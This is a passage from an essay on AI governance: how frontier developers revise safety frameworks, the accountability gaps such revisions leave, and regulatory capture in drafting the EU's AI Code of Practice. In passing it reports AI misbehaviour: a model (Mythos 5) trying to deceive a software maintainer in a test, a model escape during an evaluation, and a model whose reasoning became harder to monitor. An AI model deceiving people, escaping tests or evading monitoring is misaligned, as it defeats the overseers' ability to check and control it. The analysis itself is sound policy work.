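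This is close to experimentalism, and the EU's AI Act has elements of both. But once the rules are detailed, experimentalists expect to keep rewriting them, as European electricity regulators did. A regulator that considers the rules finished will find them hard to reopen because, as The Regulatory Review's essay points out, agreement on a rule is hard to win and institutions prefer stability to revision. Hardening therefore suits requirements that go out of date slowly, such as incident reporting, better than it suits tests.

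*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that the government set outcomes and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. For example, the government might require that a model not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do. Each private regulator would design its own tests and apply them to the developers that hired it. Developers would have to hire a regulator but could switch to another, and a regulator that failed to deliver the outcome could lose its licence. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

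The design has an advantage over peer review between rivals, because the private regulators have a commercial reason to find better tests and can revise them without waiting for a legislature. But there may be too few frontier developers to support several private regulators, and Hadfield acknowledges that the market needs enough scale for competition. Measuring the outcome is harder still. A government can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but catastrophes are too rare for a count to distinguish good regulators from bad ones. A private regulator whose clients carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and one whose clients carry a 0.1% risk has about a 99% chance. The government would therefore have to judge the quality of the tests directly, although it hoped to delegate that task.

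Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that passes yearly audits by a licensed private body gets protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It stays liable if its own model escapes from a test and causes harm. Ordinary liability is the penalty default, which pushes developers to join because they dislike leaving the standard of care to unpredictable juries. The scheme also creates some of the common fate that AI developers lack. If the government revokes a private body's licence, every developer certified by that body loses protection, so each has a reason to avoid a lax one. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, and a government may hesitate to strip several leading companies of protection at once.

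Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* to hold back most restrictions for now and build up the government's ability to regulate later. In a shorter piece, Bullock (2026) lists measures such as reporting duties, whistleblower protections, better laboratory security and easier hiring of technical experts. He notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Hadfield's proposed registry of frontier models would fit this approach. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they trained a model, how they tested it and what they know about its risks, without having to meet any standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration could quickly halt its use.

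In the staleness formula, this capacity shortens L. An agency that already has the experts and the data can write a rule in weeks that would otherwise take a year. Bullock regards the approach as compatible with private regulators, liability and flexible duties to manage risk. The Regulatory Review's essay objects to the waiting, which it compares to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up, and argues that deciding not to act also shapes what happens. Waiting is reasonable if smaller failures give warning before large ones. To benefit from such a warning, a government would have to decide beforehand what evidence would make it act. Otherwise, it could spend the time it had gained arguing over whether to act.

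## Who answers for rules that keep changing

In every regime described so far, somebody can rewrite the rules. The regimes depend on this power, but it also makes holding anyone responsible harder when something goes wrong.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A rule therefore has an accountability gap if there is no good answer to who must explain, to whom, on what evidence, or with what consequence.

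Revising a rule can leave gaps in accountability. If one team wrote the old rule, another wrote the new one and a third ran the test, nobody may have to explain the result as a whole. A company may have to explain to a regulator why it broke a rule, but only to its own board why it replaced one. The evidence for the change may be confidential even if the rule is public. And the penalty for breaking a rule does not apply to someone who changes the rule before acting against it.

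### Five gaps

A company can relax a rule before it has to comply. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it, so it never breached the earlier version. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

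The evidence for a change may be unpublished. The American agencies could raise the threshold in their classified benchmark without anyone outside the scheme knowing. Even a reviewer with good access may be unable to share what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in a November securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

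Under California's SB 53, a company can also faithfully follow a weak framework. The legal minimum can even become a reason to do less. Microsoft used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations. California and the EU both require a yearly review.

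Responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody decides. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, several groups of OpenAI staff saw warning signs, but nobody decided to end the evaluation. A similar problem could arise under the EU's code, which lets developers choose their own thresholds. If a threshold turned out to be too high, the developer could blame the code, and the AI Office could blame the developer.

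Finally, the people a rule is meant to protect may have no part in reviewing it. Only signatories can join the EU's Taskforce, and the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no say in how AISI ran its test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that Anthropic revised its policy without consulting affected people, safety researchers or governments. The paper also finds that there is no body to which companies must justify their safety decisions. That was largely true of voluntary commitments in April, but since August the EU's AI Office has been able to demand explanations.

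### What companies disclose when they revise

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers can learn from companies' own accounts of changes to their commitments. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, looking for changes in, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it binds the company. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation from the company, and the other four, all by xAI, came without one.

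In the eight revisions that companies explained, 64% of the 392 important changes were not clear from the company's account. For about half of these, the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. It did not mention the rest at all. Google DeepMind, for example, had included a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example in its definition of one threshold. It removed the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a weaker clause on third-party evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

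Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a list of recommendations. Companies did not clearly disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The difference nearly disappears if a vague mention counts as disclosure, so companies seem to describe these changes more vaguely rather than omit them much more often.

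An AI model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked the results, although repeated runs and other models gave mostly the same results. No comparable figure exists for other industries. The totals are still more informative than a few examples of weakened promises, because Zhu also counted the improvements.

### A threshold that moves

Suppose a developer gives novices a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work of making biological weapons, to test whether its models could help with the real work. Under the developer's framework, a model crosses the threshold if it at least doubles the novices' success rate. The developer must then add stronger filters and tighter security before releasing the model, and adding them would take three months.

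In May, five of 50 novices succeed without the model (10%) and nine of 50 succeed with an early version (18%). The model is close to the threshold but has not crossed it. On 1 June, the developer changes the threshold to a success rate of at least 30% among novices using the model. It then tests the finished model, and 12 of 50 succeed (24%). On 10 June, it releases the model and reports full compliance with its framework. On 30 June, it publishes the new text and gives as its reason that doubling a low success rate need not be dangerous.

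The report of compliance is accurate, and the reason for the revision has some merit. A model that raised the success rate from 1% to 2% would have crossed the old threshold without being much use to a terrorist. However, the revision did relax a duty, since the old text would have required three months of extra work on this model and the new text requires none.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects frontier developers to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it but seems harmless, though he would rather they honoured it. He also expects them to take precautions when a model is plainly dangerous but has not technically crossed the line. Companies do sometimes accept inconvenient results. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

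A court could do little about the revision itself. California's Attorney General can sue a developer for violating its framework or making a materially false statement, but this developer followed the framework in force. Its stated reason for the revision would be easier to challenge. If internal messages showed that the developer moved the threshold mainly to avoid a delay, its published justification might count as a false statement. A court can order the company to produce those messages, but only after somebody has sued.

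A dispute from February 2026 shows how much can depend on wording. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had then released the model without safeguards that the company's framework required against a model deceiving its developer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI gave this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, and also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that kind of independence.

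The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that after the July break-in, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. A court could have settled what the framework required. A company that interprets an unclear rule while releasing a model has about as much freedom as one that rewrites the rule.

**A regulator** with the AI Office's powers could do more. In the invented case, it would receive the new framework within five business days of its approval, before the release on 10 June. It could ask for the test results, run its own evaluation and request corrective measures. Unlike California's officials, it could also reject the new threshold as poorly justified, even though the developer had followed its own framework.

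A peer reviewer would probably notice that 50 novices are too few. When 12 of 50 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The test therefore does not show that the model is below even the new threshold, and the developer should have recruited more people before deciding. But the reviewer could not require it to. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Nothing in Anthropic's policy makes such a finding binding.

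The company may also control whether the criticism is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For reviews that its policy requires, Anthropic promises to let reviewers publish anything that is not confidential. But the policy automatically requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the AI research threshold. Anthropic redefined that threshold in 2026, which also changed when an outside review is required, although its trustees can ask for one at any time.

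**The public** could compare the old and new texts and complain, if someone had kept a copy of the old one. Anyone could work out that 24% is more than double 10% if the developer published the success rates, but if it reported only that the model was below the threshold, outsiders could not tell that the old rule would have delayed the release.

### When justifying a change is stricter than following a rule

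An experimentalist would reply that informed peers are harder for a developer to satisfy than an inspector. The inspector in this example checks only that 24% is less than 30%. Under dynamic accountability, peers who know how such tests can mislead would require the developer to explain why it moved the threshold in June and why it chose 30%.

This reply is convincing when the company cannot ignore its peers. The heads of American nuclear utilities had to explain their worst grades to people who ran reactors, and a regulator could shut their plants. METR's reviewers have had the expertise and much of the evidence, but Anthropic could carry on whatever they concluded. Peers who hear a company's explanation after it releases a model can improve the next rule, but they cannot protect anyone from that model.

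Peers are also badly placed to decide how much risk other people should bear. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives two examples from OpenAI's report on Astra. When the model refused dangerous tasks in tests of its abilities, OpenAI counted each refusal as a success because it might hide a real ability, choosing to overestimate the danger rather than miss it. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. Experts can estimate how much harder monitoring has become, but they have no special authority to decide that the public should accept the resulting risk.

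Legislatures should decide that, at least by setting a minimum that no revision may go below. Courts are needed when a company withholds evidence or when someone outside the peer group has been harmed. Publicity matters most when all the peers benefit from leniency, as the EU's signatories did when they discussed clauses that let them respond to a careless competitor.

### Remedies and what they cost

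The easiest remedy is to publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. Anthropic has done this for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu found that the company's long explanation of that version left 58 of 86 important changes unclear. Readers of a marked-up text can still miss an important change among trivial ones, so Zhu proposes that developers also list every important change and its direction. The EU's AI Office receives each new version, so it could make such lists itself, which would add little work for companies.

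California and the EU already require companies to explain their revisions, but one broad explanation can cover dozens of changes. The law could require companies to give a reason for each relaxation and to state what the old text would have required for their current models. The developer in the example would then have had to disclose the three months it saved. Such a duty might make lawyers even more reluctant to approve precise promises.

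A stronger remedy would keep the old rule binding until outsiders had reviewed its replacement, so that a company could not relax a rule just before breaking it. But a mistaken rule would also stay in force longer, so the delay should apply only to relaxations and should have a time limit. Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. In the example, a 30-day wait would be a much smaller burden than the three months of extra work. It will not always be clear which changes count as relaxations. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 54 weakened a commitment in one respect and strengthened it in another. Treating such mixed changes as relaxations would be safer.

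Somebody must also decide what happens if the reviewers object. A regulator would be a better choice than Anthropic's trustees, who could not reliably do this because the board only has to consult them about revisions. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can also overrule the trustees.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should examine the assumptions behind a rule. Anyone reassured by a test result is assuming that the evaluators thought of every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test task would also fail at the real one, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear well before the danger. Developers would have to publish and justify their assumptions, except where publication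 would help an attacker. Development would stop if independent experts judged the justifications inadequate.

This would make revisions easier to judge, because a developer would have to show which assumption had changed. In the example, it would have to explain why 50 novices were enough. But Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, especially for models that might act on their own. Applying their proposal strictly would therefore halt much of frontier development now. A government unwilling to do that could still require developers to list their assumptions, and treat a reassuring test as weak evidence wherever the justification was poor.

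Some decisions rest more on values than on factual assumptions. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such decisions. Developers would state what they chose at each point and why, but the office would not prescribe the answer. It could then compare companies and challenge the outliers. The taxonomy would cover corporate decisions as well as testing methods. Anthropic, for example, gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, then promised to host outside evaluators a few days later. Either decision may have been reasonable, but nobody could require the company to justify it. The taxonomy would add paperwork and would need regular revision to include new kinds of decisions.

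Audits can test whether a company's disclosures are true. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would see far more than someone reading a report, though they would have to protect trade secrets and would depend on the company for access. The evaluators should also keep old versions of the company's framework because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

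Employees may know about a change before any auditor does. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. But a relaxation that the board has properly approved is not a breach, so an employee of the invented developer who knew why the threshold had moved might have nothing to report under such a scheme. The protection should therefore also cover concerns about revisions. Wider protection increases the risk of leaks and may make some staff more guarded when discussing drafts.

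None of these measures lets affected people take part in the review. A developer or regulator could publish each proposed relaxation for comment, as European water officials do with some of their draft guidance. Members of the public could not see the confidential evidence, and organised groups would probably submit most of the comments. But the consultation could run during the same 30 days as the outside review, so it need not delay the revision further.

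## How companies can capture the cycle

Companies can use each revision of a testing rule to improve it or to weaken it. Rule-makers cannot simply exclude them, because developers know their models better than anyone else. A change can also be right even if it benefits the company that wants it. Anthropic, for example, was probably right to drop its sixfold safety buffer, even though doing so also made its policy easier to comply with.

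### What would prove capture

Capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of those regulated and away from the public's. According to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, anyone who alleges it should show three things:

1. what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that critics could show it to be mistaken
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
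3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Many accusations of capture rest only on who gained from a rule. In 1927, American regulators refused to open more frequencies to radio broadcasting. This protected existing stations from competitors, and scholars came to see it as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe later research that found no sign of improper pressure from the broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

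Almost no case meets the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think that American airline regulation in the early 1970s came closest, but they have doubts even about that. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify. The definition also requires intent, which excludes officials who have absorbed an industry's outlook without anyone planning it. The standard is therefore more useful for judging the strength of evidence than for deciding whether capture has occurred.

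For a testing rule, establishing the second point requires comparing what the old and new versions would require for the same model. Establishing the third requires evidence such as lobbying papers or records of meetings. A developer relaxing its own framework is not an example of capture, because no public body could have refused the change.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the regulation does so much harm that abolishing or replacing it would be better. They suspect that strong capture is rare. The distinction matters because people who believe that any capture ruins a regulator usually recommend deregulation, which would leave the public worse off when capture is weak.

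In the classic theory, established companies use regulation to keep out new competitors. Moss and Carpenter think companies now more often try to weaken or avoid rules. Ball agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors, but warns that other groups, including lawyers, universities and healthcare companies that AI threatens economically, could capture a central AI regulator.

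### Counting influence

The best direct evidence on American AI policy comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Experts named lobbying and similar advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

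Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. These counts measure informed opinion, and the list probably prompted some of the answers. The researchers also did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so no current employee could dispute the others' account.

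In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 reported instances in 100 news articles. Two people read each article independently. They first chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers had shared 25 of the articles among themselves, and 40% of these mentioned lobbying, compared with only 3% of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Reuters may report too little lobbying, but the gap suggests that examples collected by worried researchers are a poor guide to how common it is. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure the extent of capture.

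### Four ways to steer a revision

A regulator revising a test has to know what current models can do and where the old test failed, and developers hold most of this information. A developer can withhold an awkward result, publicise a favourable one, and propose a test that suits its model. If the regulator has nothing better, it adopts the proposal, which then becomes the starting point for the next revision. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have data that officials lack.

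The outcome can favour the industry even if the regulator is honest. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who argues that regulators of complex industries sometimes have to rely on information from the companies they regulate. He adds that the public may still be better off under the resulting rules than under a ban or no rules at all.

Evaluators are vulnerable to pressure from developers because they need access to unreleased models and money to pay their staff, some of whom may hope to work for a developer later. Suppose an evaluator has three clients, each providing a third of its income. Even if no client threatens it, its managers know that a harsh report might lose them the next contract, so they soften a sentence or postpone a difficult question. More frequent reviews increase the income from each client and give the managers more occasions to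 be cautious.

Good figures on evaluators' funding and careers are scarce, so the evidence comes mostly from single cases. After their investigation at OpenAI, METR's researchers admitted that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected some of their editing. But METR has also publicly found Anthropic's reasoning inadequate and kept its access.

The evidence on job moves between government and industry comes from politics. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This suggests a connection but does not show that the hire secured the second seat. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, and some expected more of them once there were rules to interpret.

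Testers may also come to see the world as developers do. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture", in which regulators sincerely believe they serve the public best by doing what the industry wants. A tester who shares a developer's assumptions will look for the risks the developer already takes seriously and may dismiss an outsider's worry as uninformed. In seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts thought the status of executives and engineers influenced policymakers. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry, as Kwak believes financial regulators did with banks. Some shared outlook is unavoidable, because most people who know enough to review a frontier model learned from the same research.

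Finally, a party can win by outlasting the others. Each revision reopens the negotiation, and participants have to read the new draft, attend meetings and write a response. The second draft of the EU's code appeared on 19 December 2024, with comments due by 15 January. The European Commission scheduled a working group meeting for every day of that week. The third draft followed on 11 March, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until 30 March to respond. A large company can assign a different specialist to each working group, but many nonprofits had only one or two people for the whole process.

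### How the EU drafted its code

About 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the code, led by 13 independent experts, but they did not have equal access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that model providers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies were invited, nearly half of the total. Other participants mostly submitted written questions through an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Sources also told the investigators that the other participants never received the minutes of the providers' workshops that the organisers had promised.

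Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) add in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies later had exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a retired Commission official, and Oueslati works for a nonprofit that studies AI governance. De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the talks in protest at the industry's influence.

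Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants in drafting the AI Code of Practice heavily outnumbered model developers. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for providers, which the Commission's own timetable lists. There was good reason to hold these workshops, because the providers would have to carry out the measures, but that did not require keeping the minutes from everyone else.

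The Commission also hired three consultancies to support the drafting, and all had ties to model providers. One received a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Another belonged to Accenture, a partner of several providers. The third, a think tank, had large technology companies among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summaries can affect what drafters notice, but the investigation did not show that these were biased.

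Unequal access matters most if it changed the text. On outside evaluation, the record is mixed.

| Text | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Providers could exempt themselves more easily than under the third draft |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Required, with exemptions for internal expertise and for "similarly safe" models |
| Lobbying paper, April 2025 | Optional, and encouraged only if the model adds risk, the provider lacks expertise and qualified assessors exist |
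| Final code, July 2025 | Required, unless the model is "similarly safe" or the provider can find nobody qualified |

The comparison of the second and third drafts comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It welcomed the tighter conditions but thought the code as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, saw the third draft as a weakening because of its exemptions. The lobbying paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that the draft went too far, since the AI Act allows internal testing, few outsiders are qualified, and nobody yet has good criteria for judging their tests. The lobby register of the Bundestag (2025), Germany's parliament, records that the economics ministry received the paper on 8 April.

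The industry did not get the optional rule that the paper requested. The final code has no exemption for internal expertise. It does have one for "similarly safe" models, but that exemption was already in the third draft, so the April paper cannot have caused it. The code also still requires every provider to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, a requirement the paper had opposed.

The evidence of capture is stronger on discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made it optional. ANSA (2025) reported that legislators who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law. The Act is a reasonable benchmark for the public interest because elected legislators agreed on it.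 The papers show both that the rules shifted in the industry's favour and that the industry deliberately sought this.

It is uncertain whether the lobbying caused the change. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the new list to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities. The drafters could have reached that reading on their own. If lobbying caused the change, it was probably weak capture, since even the Ada Lovelace Institute considered the third draft significant progress overall.

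Companies could also threaten not to sign the code. Meta said in February 2025, before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials measured the code's success by its signatures, which let companies demand concessions in return for signing. They point out that the Commission could adopt the code as the official standard without the companies' signatures. If the Commission had a credible plan to do so, companies would gain less by refusing to sign at the next revision.

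### Whether frequent revision helps or hurts

The experimentalist cycle arguably protects against capture, because a company that wins a lenient rule has to defend it at the next review, in front of people who have evidence of how it worked. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, argue that reviewing old rules makes capture much harder for this reason. Economists have made a similar case for dividing oversight among several regulators, because a company would have to win over all of them.

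OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework, for example, lasted only three months before the EU's code required signatories to assess manipulation.

Whether shorter cycles deter lobbying depends on what each party can afford. Let V be what a lenient rule is worth to a company per year, T the number of years the rule lasts, q the amount by which lobbying raises the chance of getting it, and K the cost of lobbying in one round. Lobbying pays when

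q × V × T > K.

In an invented example, V is €20 million, q is 20% and K is €1 million. If the rule lasts two years, the company spends €1 million for an expected gain of €8 million. If it lasts six months, the expected gain falls to €2 million, which is still worth the cost. A nonprofit with €200,000 a year for this work, and costs of €150,000 a round, can easily attend one round every two years. With a round every six months, it can afford only two of the four rounds held over two years, while the company still has a financial reason to lobby in all of them.

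If a safeguard's supporters cannot return to contest later rounds, its loss may become permanent. Suppose that each round carries a 20% chance of removing a particular safeguard. If nobody ever restores it, the chance that it is gone after five rounds is 67%. If its supporters have a 60% chance of restoring it at each later round, that chance falls to about 25%. Frequent revision therefore makes capture harder if supporters can return after a loss, but otherwise makes it easier.

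Adding reviewers also helps only up to a point. McCarty's analysis suggests that splitting oversight of a complex industry can leave each agency with too little expertise and make it more dependent on the companies. Three evaluators who all rely on the same developer for access also provide a weaker check than three independent ones would.

### Giving public-interest groups a place in the bargain

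In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for capture. They thought that regulators and companies often achieve more by cooperating than by fighting, but that cooperation also makes capture possible. They would therefore give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take the company to court. If the regulator ignored a violation as a favour to the company, the group could still act on it, so the favour would be worth much less. Other groups could compete for the seat in case the first became too friendly with the company or the regulator.

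If this approach were applied to the EU's code, a group could read full Model Reports, attend when the AI Office discussed a threshold with a developer, and sue. This would go far beyond the written questions that most participants could submit in 2025.

It is hard to justify giving a group full access to a report that describes how a model might help somebody make a weapon. A group could also block a sensible compromise because its supporters expect it to be tough. It is also unclear which group should have the seat, since an organisation that campaigns on privacy may know little about biosecurity. Moss and Carpenter cite research by Daniel Schwarcz, who found that consumer representatives work best when they share a clear purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy. Fossum's criticism of experimentalism implies a further objection, which is that such representatives are unelected.

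An open invitation to comment may achieve part of the aim more cheaply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew more than 60 submissions on its draft, with academia, business and nonprofits each contributing at least a quarter. Lobbying is much less balanced. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. But the number of submissions doesn't show how much influence each group had, and commenting gives nobody the power to enforce a rule.

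### When a call for evidence is a way to delay

An experimentalist regime revises its rules in response to evidence, so an opponent can delay a revision by asking for more evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write that in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased science to cast doubt on the risks and then argued that the evidence was too uncertain to act on. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

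Casper and colleagues warn that the same could happen in AI. They criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers, five of whom had undisclosed industry ties. The article later acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Disclosure would have helped readers, but the affiliations do not make the argument wrong. The article asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, which is reasonable when a mistaken rule would be costly and hard to reverse. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because smokers were already dying, whereas the worst harms from AI are still forecasts.

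Whether a proposed rule should have to wait for strong evidence depends partly on whether the rule would itself produce evidence. Casper and colleagues would accept demanding standards of proof for some restrictions, but not for duties to test, report and disclose, because the proof may never arrive without them. The lobbying paper of April 2025 overlooked this when it gave the immaturity of evaluation science as a reason to make outside evaluation optional, since evaluators learn largely by evaluating. Its point about the shortage of qualified people was better, and would have justified phasing the duty in.

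A call for evidence can also lead to rules that help supply it, as it did in California. Governor Newsom justified his 2024 veto by saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The veto delayed regulation by a year, but SB 53 now produces some of the information Newsom had found missing.

### Safeguards and their limits

A legal right of access does the most to prevent capture, because it weakens both developers' control of information and their hold over evaluators. The AI Office can already demand access to models, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. These experts do not have to stay on good terms with a developer to do their work. But the more often the Commission uses them, the more people will handle sensitive systems, so their work needs strict security.

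Independent funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers for money, but they would still depend on them for access. A government could charge developers a fee, as New York plans to do for its own oversight, and let a public body choose and pay the evaluators. The public body would need staff who can recognise good work. Moss and Carpenter note that American health agencies with their own scientific expertise have stayed more independent of industry than the agency that regulates gun dealers. McCarty adds that such staff need careers that do not depend on working for the regulated companies.

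Rotating reviewers would make it harder for testers and developers to grow too close, but a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems, and few people are qualified. One possible compromise is to mix permanent and temporary reviewers, as INPO does with its inspectors. Borrowing reviewers from competing AI developers would create other problems, so the temporary ones would have to come from universities, government institutes and nonprofits.

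Disclosing contacts is comparatively easy. Anyone can read the April 2025 paper because Germany requires lobbyists to register such documents. The AI Office could publish the papers it receives, a list of its meetings and a summary of each. *Audit Cards (2025)* found that the code's third draft called for checks on outside evaluators' conflicts of interest but did not require companies to include them in the Model Report. That requirement would be easy to add. Disclosure supplies the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's third requirement calls for, though it doesn't prevent influence.

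Reserved seats on a body such as the EU's Signatory Taskforce would let public-interest groups hear the companies' arguments and answer them before the AI Office decides. The groups would also need money to attend. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* suggests splitting the code into modules so that each group can follow only the parts it knows about, which would lower the cost of taking part. In the invented example, a grant of €200,000 over two years, a fifth of what the company spends on one round, would let the nonprofit attend all four.
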